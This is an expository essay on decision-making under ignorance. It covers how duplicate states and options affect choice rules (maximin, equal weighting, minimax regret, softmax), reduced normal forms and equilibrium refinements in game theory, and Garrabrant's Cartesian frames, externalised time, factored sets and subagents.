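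Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, wanted to characterise complete ignorance without presupposing a fixed list of states. One of their conditions is that deleting repetitious states doesn't change which options are best. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, thinks this condition best captures the idea of complete ignorance, because it means that dividing a state into substates doesn't affect the decision.

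As Maskin reports, Arrow and Hurwicz proved that if a rule ignores duplicate columns and meets a few other conditions that look harmless, its ranking of rows can depend only on each row's best and worst entries. The other conditions are that relabelling columns makes no difference, that a row at least as good as another in every column ranks at least as high, and that the ranking is transitive and doesn't change when other rows become available.

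We can see why with the numbers from the seaside road. In a table with two columns, the rows (1, 7) and (7, 1) must tie, because swapping the columns turns each into the other. Copying the first column gives (1, 1, 7) and (7, 7, 1), which must still tie. But (7, 7, 1) also ties with (1, 7, 7), because swapping the first and last columns turns one into the other. By transitivity, (1, 1, 7) ties with (1, 7, 7). The seaside row (1, 5, 7) is at least as good as (1, 1, 7) in every column and no better than (1, 7, 7) in any, so it ties with both. How much the driver enjoys the seaside road under cloud therefore makes no difference, as long as the value is between 1 and 7.

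This is hard to accept, since (1, 7, 7) is better than (1, 1, 7) in one column and equal in the others. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) uses essentially the same sequence of tables to prove that a rule that ranks one row strictly above another whenever it is never worse and sometimes better cannot also satisfy all of column duplication, transitivity, symmetry between two columns when neither is more probable, and the condition that extra rows don't affect the ranking. Gustafsson finds the other conditions plausible and rejects column duplication. He thinks critics who reject equal weighting because it depends on how we divide up the states would have to reject every plausible rule for the same reason.

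Each of the rules that ignore copies violates one of the other conditions. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule can rank two rows equally even when one is better, as with (1, 7, 7) and (1, 1, 7). Leximin fixes this problem in maximin by comparing the second-worst entries when the worst ones tie, then the third-worst, and so on, but its rankings can change when a column is copied. It ranks (1, 7) and (7, 1) equally, but after we copy the first column, it prefers (7, 7, 1) to (1, 1, 7).

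Another possibility is to give up the transitivity of indifference, which avoids the argument about the cloudy day. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, show that rules based on invariance under changes to the states have to allow cases where an agent is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but not between x and z. Such rules still depend mainly on the best and worst outcomes, but the columns in which better or worse outcomes occur can make a second-order difference.

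Minimax regret violates the condition on extra rows. Say the driver could also take a ferry that is worth 0 in rain, 0 under cloud and 11 in sun. The largest regret is now 6 for the highway (in sun), 5 for the ferry (in rain and under cloud) and 4 for the seaside road. The driver should therefore take the seaside road, though she should have taken the highway before the ferry was available, so adding an option she doesn't take has changed her choice.

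### Columns in which nothing she does matters

One might also want to ignore some columns that aren't duplicates. If we add a meteor column like the one in the umbrella example to the driver's table, with a utility of 0 for both roads, the new table isn't outcome equivalent to the old one, because it contains a new outcome. Still, it seems odd that the chance of a meteor should affect which road she takes.

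The extra column does change the ranking under rules that look only at extremes. Under maximin the roads now tie, since both have a worst entry of 0. Hurwicz's rule with α = 1/2 used to favour the highway by 5 to 4, and now favours the seaside by 3.5 to 2.5. Under equal weighting the highway stays ahead, because the column adds the same amount to both totals. Maskin makes this invariance a condition, *independence of non-discriminating states*, and proves that equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies it together with symmetry, continuity, strict dominance and consistency when the set of available options changes.

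Minimax regret ignores copies, and it also ignores the meteor, since every option has a regret of 0 in that column. If we also want the ranking to be independent of which other options are available, we have to choose between ignoring copied columns and ignoring columns where the agent's choice makes no difference. I find the second more important, because changing roads to avoid a meteor that would hit both seems like a mistake, while an agent who counts a copied column twice may have had a reason to list it twice.

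### What a repeated column might record

Suppose a bag holds one red ball, one white ball and three yellow ones. The driver knows that somebody will draw a ball and that red means rain, white means cloud and yellow means sun. A table with a column for each ball has three identical sunny columns. If we delete two of them and weight the remaining columns equally, sun gets a probability of 1/3 instead of the correct 3/5, because the three sunny columns stood for three different balls.

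A defender of equal weighting can say that the winds are like the yellow balls. Sinn (1980) argues that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of n states a probability of 1/n. He thinks this fills a gap in Savage's theory, which requires the decision maker to use subjective probabilities but doesn't specify which ones.

The reply is that we know each ball in the bag is equally likely to be drawn, but we have no reason to think that a sunny day with a north wind is as likely as rain. The modeller could just as well have divided rainy days into ten kinds by how hard it rains, which would give rain ten times the weight. Gustafsson quotes a similar challenge from the economist Ken Binmore, who asks why someone who knows nothing about the states should accept that duplicates correspond to different but equally probable states.

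A defender of equal weighting might answer that the rule should apply only to states that seem equally likely. This is sensible, but the modeller then has to judge the probabilities first and express them by the number of columns, so the rule no longer derives probabilities from ignorance. Writing the probabilities down would be clearer.

If every table is collapsed before a rule is applied, outcome-equivalent frames always get the same advice, up to relabelling, whatever the rule. But which columns are duplicates depends on which rows are available, so adding a row can change the choice between the existing ones. Suppose the rule is to take averages after collapsing. In the table with three winds, the collapse has one sunny column and the highway wins by 5 to 4.33. Now suppose a lake road opens, worth 0 in rain, 0 under cloud, and 0, 1 or 2 in sun depending on the wind. This road is terrible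 in all weathers, so the driver would never take it, but it makes the sunny columns different. The collapse therefore keeps all five columns, and under this rule the driver should switch from the highway to the seaside, which now wins by 5.4 to 5.

Gustafsson considers a principle that avoids this. It counts two states as different if and only if some *possible* option has different outcomes in them, even if that option is unavailable. The lake road was possible before it opened, so its opening doesn't affect the list of states. As he admits, the principle would probably produce an enormous number of states, because for almost any way of splitting a state, some conceivable act has different outcomes in the resulting parts. It also gives no reason to think that all those states are equally likely.

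### Merging columns that have probabilities

The bag suggests a better approach, which is to attach the weights to the columns explicitly. Let P be a probability measure on the set E of environment states. If E is finite, the expected utility of an option a is the sum of P(e)·u(a·e) over all e, where u is the utility function. When we merge duplicate columns, we add their weights, so the merged column ê has the weight

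P̂(ê) = the sum of P(e′) over all duplicates e′ of e, including e itself.

Merging duplicate columns and adding their probabilities leaves every expected utility unchanged, because the duplicates have the same entry in each row and we can factor that entry out of the sum. If each of the five columns in the table with three winds has probability 1/5, the merged table has weights of 1/5 for rain, 1/5 for cloud and 3/5 for sun. The seaside road has an expected utility of 0.2 + 1 + 4.2 = 5.4 in the merged table, the same as in the original.

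Deleting spare columns was harmless for plain frames, but it is therefore wrong for frames with probabilities. If we deleted two of the sunny columns along with their weights, the remaining weights would add up to 3/5. Rescaling them to add up to 1 would give each remaining column a weight of 1/3 and reverse the advice.

We also need a stricter standard of sameness for frames with probabilities. Two such frames should count as the same only if we can match their collapses so that both the entries and the merged weights agree. The driver's three-column and five-column tables, each with equal weights, fail this test. Equal weighting leads to different choices in the two tables because it gives sun a different probability in each, so expected utility should treat them differently.

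This also explains how expected utility avoids Gustafsson's theorem. Suppose the columns in the table with the rows (1, 7) and (7, 1) each have probability 1/2, so that the rows tie. If we split the first column in half, the weights become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the rows (1, 1, 7) and (7, 7, 1) still tie at 4. Swapping the first and last entries of (7, 7, 1) would give (1, 7, 7), which is worth 5.5. But the symmetry condition doesn't allow this swap, because it applies only when neither column is more probable than the other, and the last column is twice as probable as the first.

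Garrabrant and colleagues want the theory to be able to express that an agent maximises expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities, which they leave to future work. The definition of a morphism already contains part of what they need. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) consists of functions g from A to B and h from F to E such that a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a and f. We can use h to turn a probability measure on F into one on E by giving each e the total probability of the states f with h(f) = e. The option a then has the same expected utility in C as g(a) has in D. If C and D are outcome equivalent, transferring the probabilities to the other frame and back can only move them between duplicate states, which changes no expected utility.

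A different construction puts a single probability measure on triples of an option, an environment state and an outcome, and gives probability 0 to every triple whose outcome isn't the entry in the cell for that option and state. If we replace a column with several copies of it, we can divide its probability equally among them, though any other division would give the same expected utilities. The drawback is that the measure also assigns probabilities to the agent's own options, while a frame leaves the agent free to choose any of them.

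People still tend to use probability models and frame models for different questions. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes both AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an agent, and Cartesian frames. AIXI looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, given a prior probability for every computable environment. The frames describe which properties of the world an agent can control.

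So far, each column has had the same probability for every row. If that probability can depend on the option, as some people think it should in Newcomb's problem, merging identical rows isn't safe either. Suppose the two ways of lacing boots have identical entries, but the bears are more likely to be about given that the person laces the left boot first. Then the two rows have different expected utilities, so someone who maximises expected utility with these probabilities wouldn't treat them as one option.

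### The second bus

If every row uses the same probabilities, duplicate rows have the same average, the same worst entry and the same regrets, so the rules above never rank one over the other. Adding a duplicate also can't raise the best entry in any column, so it doesn't change the other rows' regrets. Duplicates can cause problems for rules that choose at random and give every option some chance of being chosen.

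In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule of choice. Each option a has a positive weight v(a), and the agent chooses it with probability v(a) divided by the total weight of all available options. Suppose a commuter can take a car or a red bus, both with weight 1, so that each has probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical in every respect the commuter cares about, so it also has weight 1. The probability of going by bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although buses have not become more attractive.

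The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using recordings of music, and later writers retold it with buses. It challenges the central assumption of Luce's theory, that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Before the blue bus is added, the car and the red bus each have probability 1/2. If the two buses then split the red bus's 1/2, each gets 1/4, and the car is twice as likely as the red bus. So we can't keep Luce's constant ratios and also treat duplicates as one option.

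The *softmax* rule is a version of Luce's rule with v(a) = exp(u(a)/T), where u(a) is now the expected utility of option a. The temperature T determines how random the choice is. With equal weights on the three kinds of weather, the seaside road has an expected utility of 4.33 and the highway 5. At T = 1, the driver takes the highway with probability 0.66. If we list the seaside road twice, once for each lane, and the lane makes no difference to any outcome, the probability of taking the seaside road rises from 0.34 to 0.51.

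If an option with utility u appears k times, its copies have a total weight of k·exp(u/T), which equals exp((u + T log k)/T). Listing the option k times therefore has the same effect as adding T log k to its utility. At T = 1, listing it twice adds 0.69, slightly more than the seaside road's disadvantage of 0.67. As the temperature T approaches 0, this increase disappears and copies matter only when options tie.

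Softmax also results from maximising expected utility plus T times the *entropy* of the agent's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. Some reinforcement learning methods include such a term to encourage exploration. An agent with this objective benefits from duplicates. If the prisoner with a hundred ways of pacing his cell chooses evenly among them, he gets an entropy bonus of T log 100, or about 4.6 at T = 1. He would then accept an outcome up to 4.6 units of utility worse to move from a cell with one way of pacing to a cell with a hundred.

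Merging the duplicates before applying the rule removes the bonus, but only if they are exact duplicates. If the blue bus arrives a second later than the red one and the outcomes record arrival times, the rows differ and the probability of going by bus returns to about 2/3. Almost no two options in a detailed table are exact duplicates, so merging wouldn't help much.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (2014), by the economists Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, applies Luce's idea to attributes instead of options. The agent first picks an attribute that some available option has, with probability proportional to the attribute's weight, and then picks among the options that have it. Suppose the options are a car and two identical buses, and the attributes "car" and "bus" each have weight 10. The buses then share a probability of 1/2. If the blue bus also has wireless internet, an attribute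 with weight 1, the total weight is 21 and the buses together get 11/21, or about 0.52, so a small difference between the buses has a small effect. But applying the rule requires knowing the attributes, and a frame doesn't list them.

We could also attach the randomness to outcomes instead of options. One way to get softmax is to add a separate random number, drawn from a particular distribution, to the utility of each option and then pick the option with the highest total. Two identical buses get two draws, so they have two chances to score higher than the car. If we attach the random numbers to outcomes, identical rows always receive identical totals. The second bus can only tie with the first, and the car is still chosen half the time. This seems the most natural repair for a frame, because it uses only information the frame already contains.

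However, sometimes the number of duplicates should count. In the one-column table for the safe, 9,999 of the 10,000 rows are duplicates marked "shut". If we merged them and then chose at random between the two remaining rows, the probability of opening the safe would be 1/2 instead of 1/10,000. Each of the original rows is a different sequence of keys, and someone who types four digits at random is equally likely to type any of them.

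As with columns, we can attach weights to the rows and add them when we merge. We give each option a a base weight μ(a) and choose it with probability proportional to μ(a)·exp(u(a)/T). Merging duplicates and adding their base weights then leaves the probabilities unchanged, if we ignore which duplicate the agent takes. For the safe, "shut" gets a base weight of 9,999/10,000. For the commuter, the two buses share the base weight of 1/2 that the first bus had. We can't learn from the entries in the two tables that the cases need different treatment. We have to know how the person at the safe picks her digits and how the commuter picks a bus.

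## Choices made over time and plans that are never tested

A policy gives an action for every history, including histories that the policy itself rules out. Suppose a walker decides at breakfast whether to stop at home or continue to the hills. On the way, a ranger may send her back. If he lets her through, she comes to a fork and goes left to a lake or right to a wood. With two choices at each of two points, she has four policies:

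| | ranger sends her back | ranger lets her through |
|---|---|---|
| **stop, and left at the fork** | home | home |
| **stop, and right at the fork** | home | home |
| **continue, then left** | back | lake |
| **continue, then right** | back | wood |

The first two rows are duplicates, so merging them leaves three rows. The two rows contain different plans for the fork, but a walker who stays at home never reaches it. The merged table therefore no longer shows what she would have done at the fork if she had reached it.

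In longer problems, most rows of the table can be duplicates. The person who checks for bears on two mornings had 1,024 policies. For each result of the first check, the outcomes depend only on the first action and the response to each result of the second check, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities. The first check has two possible results, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 different rows. Each appears 16 times, because every policy also specifies actions for four histories that its own first actions rule out.

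A walker who tosses a fair coin at each decision stays at home with probability 1/2, but if she picks evenly among the three rows left after merging, the probability is 1/3. To keep the probability at 1/2, the merged row must have the combined weight of its copies, as with the wrong codes for the safe.

### The reduced normal form

Merging each player's duplicate strategies leaves a table that game theorists call the *reduced normal form*. They usually identify duplicates by comparing payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that payoffs can coincide for two reasons. Two strategies may differ only at points that play never reaches, or they may lead to different endings that happen to be worth the same. If the table's entries are complete courses of play instead of payoffs, only the first reason remains, and the reduced table is the collapse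 of a frame whose outcomes record everything that happened.

Different game trees can have the same reduced normal form. Thompson's *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*, a memorandum from 1952, identifies four simple transformations that suffice to turn any tree into any equivalent one:

- *Coalescing* combines successive decisions by one player, so that "stop or continue, then left or right" becomes a single choice between stopping, left and right.
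- *Interchange* reverses two moves when neither player learns of the other's move before acting.
- *Adding a superfluous move* gives a player a choice that makes no difference to what follows.
- *Inflation and deflation* change whether a player can tell apart situations that differ in that player's own earlier choice. A strategy already fixes the earlier choice, so the reduced table stays the same.

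Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that one of the four transformations, inflation and deflation, is not harmless because it changes a game's strategic features. They show that two of the other three and a modified version of the last are enough to reduce any finite game in which players remember what they knew and did.

If these transformations only redraw the same problem, advice about the problem shouldn't depend on how it is drawn. Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, therefore include *invariance* among three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. The other two are backwards induction (working out the last decisions first) and iterated dominance (repeatedly removing strategies that are worse than others). Their invariance goes further than merging duplicates, because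 it also removes a strategy whose payoffs match those of a random mixture of other strategies. A frame has no counterpart to this, because its outcomes, such as a lake and a wood, can't be averaged as payoffs can.

### A threat that nobody tests

The case against looking only at the table comes from threats. Suppose a firm considers entering a market, and the firm already there can respond by sharing the market or by starting a price war. The entrant's payoff comes first:

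| | share | fight |
|---|---|---|
| **stay out** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **enter** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. "Enter, share" and "Stay out, fight" are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the entrant would get 1 instead of 2 by entering, and the incumbent gets 4 whatever it plans to do. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would share rather than carry out its threat to fight, because it would get 2 from sharing and 1 from fighting.

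Reinhard Selten's *subgame perfection*, from 1965, rules out the threat by requiring an equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, whether or not play reaches it. In 1975 he added *trembles*, small probabilities of making the wrong move. Suppose an entrant who means to stay out enters by mistake with probability 0.01. The incumbent then expects 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 2 = 3.98 from planning to share and 3.97 from planning to fight. Any positive probability of a mistake breaks the tie in favour of sharing.

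The reduced normal form doesn't merge "share" with "fight", because they differ when the entrant enters. The conflict with invariance appears once there are two ways to enter. Suppose the entrant can open a cheap shop or a luxury one, and the incumbent has to respond before it knows which:

| | share | fight |
|---|---|---|
| **stay out** | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| **cheap shop** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **luxury shop** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

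We can draw this game as two trees. In one, the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses the shop. In the other, it makes a single choice among all three options. Coalescing turns the first tree into the second, and both have the reduced normal form above.

In the two-step tree, everything after entry is a game of its own. The cheap shop is better for the entrant whatever the incumbent does, so the incumbent should share and the entrant should enter. In the one-step tree, nothing after entry is a separate game, because the incumbent doesn't know which shop it faces. Subgame perfection then allows "stay out, fight". Allowing for small mistakes, or trembles, may not rule it out either. If a mistaken entry is more likely to be with a luxury shop than a cheap one, the incumbent's best response is to fight.

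Those who think the two trees describe the same problem will blame the solution concept. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, assumes that players are far less likely to make a serious mistake than a smaller one. If the incumbent plans to fight, opening a luxury shop leaves the entrant 2 worse off than staying out, while opening a cheap shop leaves it only 1 worse off. So if the entrant enters by mistake, the shop is almost certainly cheap, and the incumbent should share, which means the threat to fight fails in both trees.

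As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger report, Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table yields an equilibrium that respects backwards induction in every tree with that table. These equilibria are *quasi-perfect*, a refinement that uses trembles much as Selten's does. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) builds on this work. It requires each solution to contain a quasi-perfect equilibrium and to stay the same when one adds strategically irrelevant strategies or players. For almost all game trees, any solution concept that meets these axioms must select from the *stable* outcomes, a notion that developed from Kohlberg and Mertens's work. So one can accept Selten's point about empty threats and still work from the reduced table.

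### When the first move slips

Selten's trembles also bear on a single agent's plans. Suppose the walker's first move can misfire, so that she sometimes sets out when she meant to stay at home and stays when she meant to set out. Add a column for this, and assume that the ranger lets her through:

| | ranger sends her back | ranger lets her through | first move slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **stop, and left at the fork** | home | home | lake |
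| **stop, and right at the fork** | home | home | wood |
| **continue, then left** | back | lake | home |
| **continue, then right** | back | wood | home |

All four rows now differ, so whether the two ways of stopping count as one option depends on whether slips belong among the environment states. Similarly, whether the cook's two ways of breaking an egg counted as one option depended on whether the egg might be rotten.

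Whether the extra column is needed also depends on the kind of slip. If the walker can slip at each step, she may find herself at the fork after meaning to stay at home, and her plan for the fork then takes effect. Suppose instead that she ticks one of the three merged policies on a form, which somebody else carries out exactly. She may tick the wrong box, but the ticked box still determines what happens, so it doesn't matter what she would have done at the fork after deciding to stay at home. The extra column therefore makes sense if she acts step by step, but the merged table is suitable if her only decision is which instructions to give.

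The column separates the rows no matter how unlikely a slip is. If we compare the two rows by expected utility instead, they tie when a slip has probability 0, but any positive probability can break the tie.

### Choosing a plan or choosing step by step

A plan that is never carried out can also be the reason for a choice. Suppose that at breakfast the walker ranks the lake above home and home above the wood. She knows that there is a pub in the wood, and that whenever she reaches the fork she changes her mind and goes right. If she could settle everything at breakfast, she would choose "continue, then left". If she has to decide step by step, she should stay at home, because setting out would take her to the wood. The merged row "stop" leaves out what she would do at the fork, which is her reason for staying.

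Decision theorists have a parallel dispute about whether a decision tree and its table call for the same choices. Take someone who prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. Kahneman and Tversky found in 1979 that preferences of this kind are common. Now let her play a game that ends with nothing 75% of the time and otherwise offers her the second choice:

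| | game ends early (75%) | gamble would win (20%) | gamble would lose (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **take the sure sum** | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| **gamble** | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

She prefers to gamble when she looks at the whole table, but prefers the sure sum once she reaches the choice. Someone who maximises expected utility never faces this conflict. If $0 has utility 0, reaching the choice multiplies the expected utilities of both rows by four, which leaves their order unchanged.

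In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that choices in a decision tree should depend only on the consequences available, and that an agent at a later point in the tree should choose as if the tree began there. Together these principles require the same choice in the tree and the table. Hammond derived expected utility from these principles and a continuity condition, so on his view the person's preferences are irrational.

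Mark Machina, also an economist, rejected the second principle in 1989. He argued that an agent who doesn't maximise expected utility may still care about the risks she has already run. She can therefore keep to her plan and gamble, although she would have taken the sure sum if the tree had begun at that choice. He illustrated this with a version of the example of the parent with one treat. After Ann wins the coin toss, Bob asks for another, arguing that the parent prefers tossing a coin to simply giving one child the treat. The parent can refuse, because Bob has already had his chance.

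The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld denies that a tree and its table always present the same problem. An agent who decides step by step has to predict her later choices, and a plan she won't follow isn't available to her now. The walker with the pub is in this position. A frame lets the agent choose any row, which suits someone who can settle on a policy and keep to it. For other agents, the modeller should delete the rows they would abandon along the way, and she needs the tree to find them.

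### Looking for the tree in the table

Garrabrant's project goes in the opposite direction, from the table to the tree. In the walker's table, both "continue" rows have the entry "back" in the first column, which suggests that she chooses between the lake and the wood after she meets the ranger. If she had to choose before meeting him, a full record would distinguish being sent back on the way to the lake from being sent back on the way to the wood. The inference fails if the outcomes leave out where she was heading.

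Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use a game with exactly this table to show that the merged version can't be the normal form of any tree in which each complete path is a separate outcome. A player who decides at two points, with at least two choices at each, has at least four strategies. The merged table has only three rows and two columns, so the walker and the ranger would each have to decide at only one point. The table has four outcomes, so the tree would have four paths.

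If the walker moved first, two of her three choices would have to end the game at once, so two rows would be constant, but only the "home" row is. If the ranger moved first, one of his choices would have to end the game at once, so one column would be constant, but none is. Letting the ranger act without knowing where she is heading doesn't help, because he would then send her back in two different outcomes.

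So we have to look for a tree whose table *collapses* to the one we have, and there may be several. Without the ranger, the table has one column with the entries "home", "lake" and "wood". A single three-way choice fits this column, and so does a choice to set out followed by a choice at the fork. Sudhölter, Rosenmüller and Peleg (2000), in *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation*, assign each table one "canonical" tree, which preserves the table's symmetries and is uniquely determined by their requirements. But they choose this tree for its mathematical properties, and the real events may have happened in a different order.

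### Moving the past into the environment

The last post in Garrabrant's series, *Time in Cartesian Frames*, takes a different approach, using a three-digit binary number as its example. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe sees it and chooses the second, and Yosef sees that and chooses the third. Yosef's frame has eight rows because he has two choices for the first digit and, for each, four ways to make the third digit depend on the second. It has four columns, one for each way Zoe's digit can depend on his first.

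The second digit isn't observable in this frame, because Yosef can't make his first digit depend on it. Yet he can clearly use it to choose the third. Garrabrant captures this by *externalising* the first digit, which means moving it from the agent into the environment:

1. Group Yosef's options by the first digit they produce. This gives two groups of four.
2. Let each new option consist of one member from each group. There are 4 × 4 = 16 such options.
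3. Let each new environment state consist of a group and one of Zoe's four policies. The resulting eight columns collapse to four, one for each combination of the first two digits.

Yosef's 16 options are now all the ways the third digit can depend on the first two, so the second digit is observable. In general, Garrabrant represents a time by a *partition* T of the outcomes, a division into non-overlapping parts, where two outcomes are in the same part if they agree on everything up to that time. Two options are in the same group if their outcomes fall in the same part of T in every environment state. Something is observable *after time T* if it is observable once we have externalised T.

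Yosef has more options after losing control of a digit because the original frame merged policies that differed only in their plans for histories his own first digit excluded. A full policy specifies the first digit and a third digit for each of the four combinations of the first two. That gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 policies, which merging reduces to eight. When the environment supplies the first digit, either digit may come up, so his plans for both cases matter.

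The same operation brings back the walker's lost distinction. Start from her merged table and externalise whether she sets out. "Stop" is the only member of its group, and the other group contains the two "continue" rows, so she has 1 × 2 = 2 options:

| | stays at home | sets out, sent back | sets out, let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| **left at the fork** | home | back | lake |
| **right at the fork** | home | back | wood |

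Externalising has the same effect as the column for slips, because in both cases something other than her choice can decide whether she sets out. It works even after merging, since the two "continue" rows still show what she can do at the fork. But it recovers only the possible plans, so if a particular walker chose "stop" from the merged table, we can't tell which way she would have gone.

A series of finer and finer partitions gives a series of frames, each representing the agent from a given time onwards. Garrabrant proves that what the agent controls can only shrink along the series, while what it observes can only grow. At first Yosef controls the first and third digits and observes neither of the first two. Once the first digit is external, he observes the first two and controls only the third. Once all three digits are external, the frame collapses to a single row, and he observes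 everything and controls nothing. Every frame keeps all the outcomes, so Yosef still has a plan for a first digit of 0 even if the digit turns out to be 1. Garrabrant calls this an "updateless" view of time.

This defines learning over time precisely, but the modeller still has to supply the partitions. In a comment on the post, Garrabrant suggests deriving them by looking for pairs of partitions such that some part of the agent could choose the first while observing the second, and asking how fine each can be for a given choice of the other. He thinks this trade-off looks a lot like time, but he doesn't develop the idea and says he has only touched the surface of the subject.

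### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant moved on to a new theory, *finite factored sets*, and explained why in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Using a frame means assuming that the agent's side and the environment's side can vary independently and together determine the outcome. He came to think that one should derive both these facts and time.

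A factored set is therefore a finite set together with several partitions of it, called *factors*, with no agent or environment built in. If we choose one part from each factor, exactly one element of the set lies in all the chosen parts. For example, the 32 strings of five binary digits have five factors, one for each digit. We can treat any partition as a question about the element, and the partition's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines the answer. One question comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. "What is the first digit?" comes before "Do the first two digits match?" because its history is only the first digit's factor, while the other question's history also includes the second's.

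Probabilities can help to find the factors. In an example from the interview, an object has a number, 0 or 1, and a colour, blue or green. It is "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness describe the object as completely as number and colour do. If both numbers are equally common and 80% of objects are green whatever their number, then 80% of the 0s are grue but only 20% of the 1s. Number is therefore independent of colour but not of grueness, which is evidence that number and colour are the factors and that grueness comes later than both.

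The theory of factored sets extends Garrabrant's view of duplicates. In Pearl's causal diagrams, one can ask which of two variables a third depends on. Garrabrant thinks this question makes no sense if the two always carry the same information, much as he sees no point in asking which of two identical rows an agent chose. He hopes to carry much of the work on frames over to factored sets, but he says he is more confused than before about how to define an agent in them.

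## Parts of agents, commitments and the boundary with the environment

When we externalised Yosef's first digit, we moved one of his choices from the agent to the environment. We can do the same with choices that belong to different people. If the agent is a football team, moving everyone except the goalkeeper into the environment leaves the goalkeeper's own frame. Garrabrant calls the goalkeeper a *subagent* of the team. He also calls an agent that has made a commitment a subagent of the agent it was before, and argues that both relations are special cases of a single one.

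Garrabrant and colleagues apply the idea to a corporation. A personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole corporation, but not of the finance department.

### Fewer options, or a share in the choice

A commitment removes rows from an agent's frame and leaves the columns unchanged. For example, if the driver with three roads rules out the countryside road, she becomes the driver with two roads. In the *committing definition*, C is a subagent of D if, up to outcome equivalence, both frames have the same environment states, C's options are a subset of D's, and the entries for C's options are the same in both frames.

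The *externalising definition* covers members of a team. X is the set of the first member's choices, Y is the set of the second member's choices, and Z is the set of states of everything else. A function k gives the outcome k(x, y, z) for each combination. The team's frame has options X × Y and environment states Z, while the first member's frame has options X and environment states Y × Z. Both frames contain the same outcomes and differ only in whether Y belongs to the agent or the environment. C is a subagent of D in this sense if C is equivalent to the first member's frame and D is equivalent to the team's.

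*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, a post in Garrabrant's series, distinguishes two kinds of subagent. Additive subagents result from commitments and have fewer options than the original agent. Multiplicative subagents, such as a team's goalkeeper, have less refined options, because each thing the goalkeeper can do leaves open what the team as a whole does.

The general definition of a subagent covers both commitments and membership in a team. Let D = (B, F, ⋆), and imagine a game in which one player chooses x, everybody else chooses y, and together they select an option b(x, y) in B. In environment state f, the outcome is b(x, y)⋆f. The player's frame has a row for each x and a column for each pair (y, f). C is a subagent of D, written C ◁ D, if C is outcome equivalent to the player's frame in some such game. If the others have only one possible choice, the player has committed to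 some of D's options. If every option in B can result from the game, the player is a member of a team whose joint frame is D.

The *decomposition theorem* of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that every subagent relation combines an additive and a multiplicative one. C ◁ D holds exactly when some frame is an additive subagent of D and has C as a multiplicative subagent. Deleting from D every option that the game can't produce gives such a frame. The deletion is a commitment, and the game can produce every option that remains, so C is a member of a team with those options. For example, a company might first forbid bribery and then leave its contracts to the sales and legal departments jointly. The sales department is then a member of a team that has fewer options than the company had.

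Replacing C and D with equivalent frames C′ and D′ never changes whether one is a subagent of the other. Equivalent frames are subagents of each other, since we can use a game in which the player picks only D's option. Subagency is transitive, so from C′ ◁ C ◁ D ◁ D′ we get C′ ◁ D′. The replacement doesn't affect the additive and multiplicative relations either, because their definitions already allow us to swap either frame for an equivalent one.

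However, two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Garrabrant's example is a team in which Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob:

| | Bob would pick cake | Bob would pick pie |
|---|---|---|
| **cake** | cake | cake |
| **pie** | pie | pie |
| **leave it to Bob** | cake | pie |

Together, Alice and Bob choose between cake and pie, so their joint frame has one column and, after merging, two rows. Alice is a subagent of this team. But if she commits to not leaving the choice to Bob, her frame loses its last row, its two columns merge, and the result is the team's frame. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice, so a subagent isn't necessarily a weaker agent.

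### A couple in which either can refuse

Since subagency ignores duplicates, it can't depend on how an agent is really put together. Suppose Mia and Tom always go out together or stay at home together. Mia proposes one or the other, and Tom either goes along with her proposal or insists on staying at home. As a couple they have four options:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **Mia proposes a walk, Tom goes along** | w1 | w2 |
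| **Mia proposes a walk, Tom insists on home** | w3 | w4 |
| **Mia proposes home, Tom goes along** | w3 | w4 |
| **Mia proposes home, Tom insists on home** | w3 | w4 |

The last three rows are duplicates. Merging them gives the original walk-and-bears table, which we used for one person who decides alone. To get Mia's own frame, we move Tom's choice into the columns:

| | safe, Tom goes along | bears, Tom goes along | safe, Tom insists | bears, Tom insists |
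|---|---|---|---|---|
| **propose a walk** | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
| **propose home** | w3 | w4 | w3 | w4 |

Nothing in this table merges, so Mia's frame is not equivalent to the couple's. The couple controls whether they go out. Mia can ensure that they stay at home but not that they go for a walk, and she controls nothing.

Tom's frame is the same as Mia's. If we move Mia's proposal into the columns, "go along" has the entries w1, w2, w3 and w4, and "insist on home" has w3, w4, w3 and w4. They go for a walk exactly when both choose it, so each can veto the walk, even though we described one as proposing and the other as having a veto.

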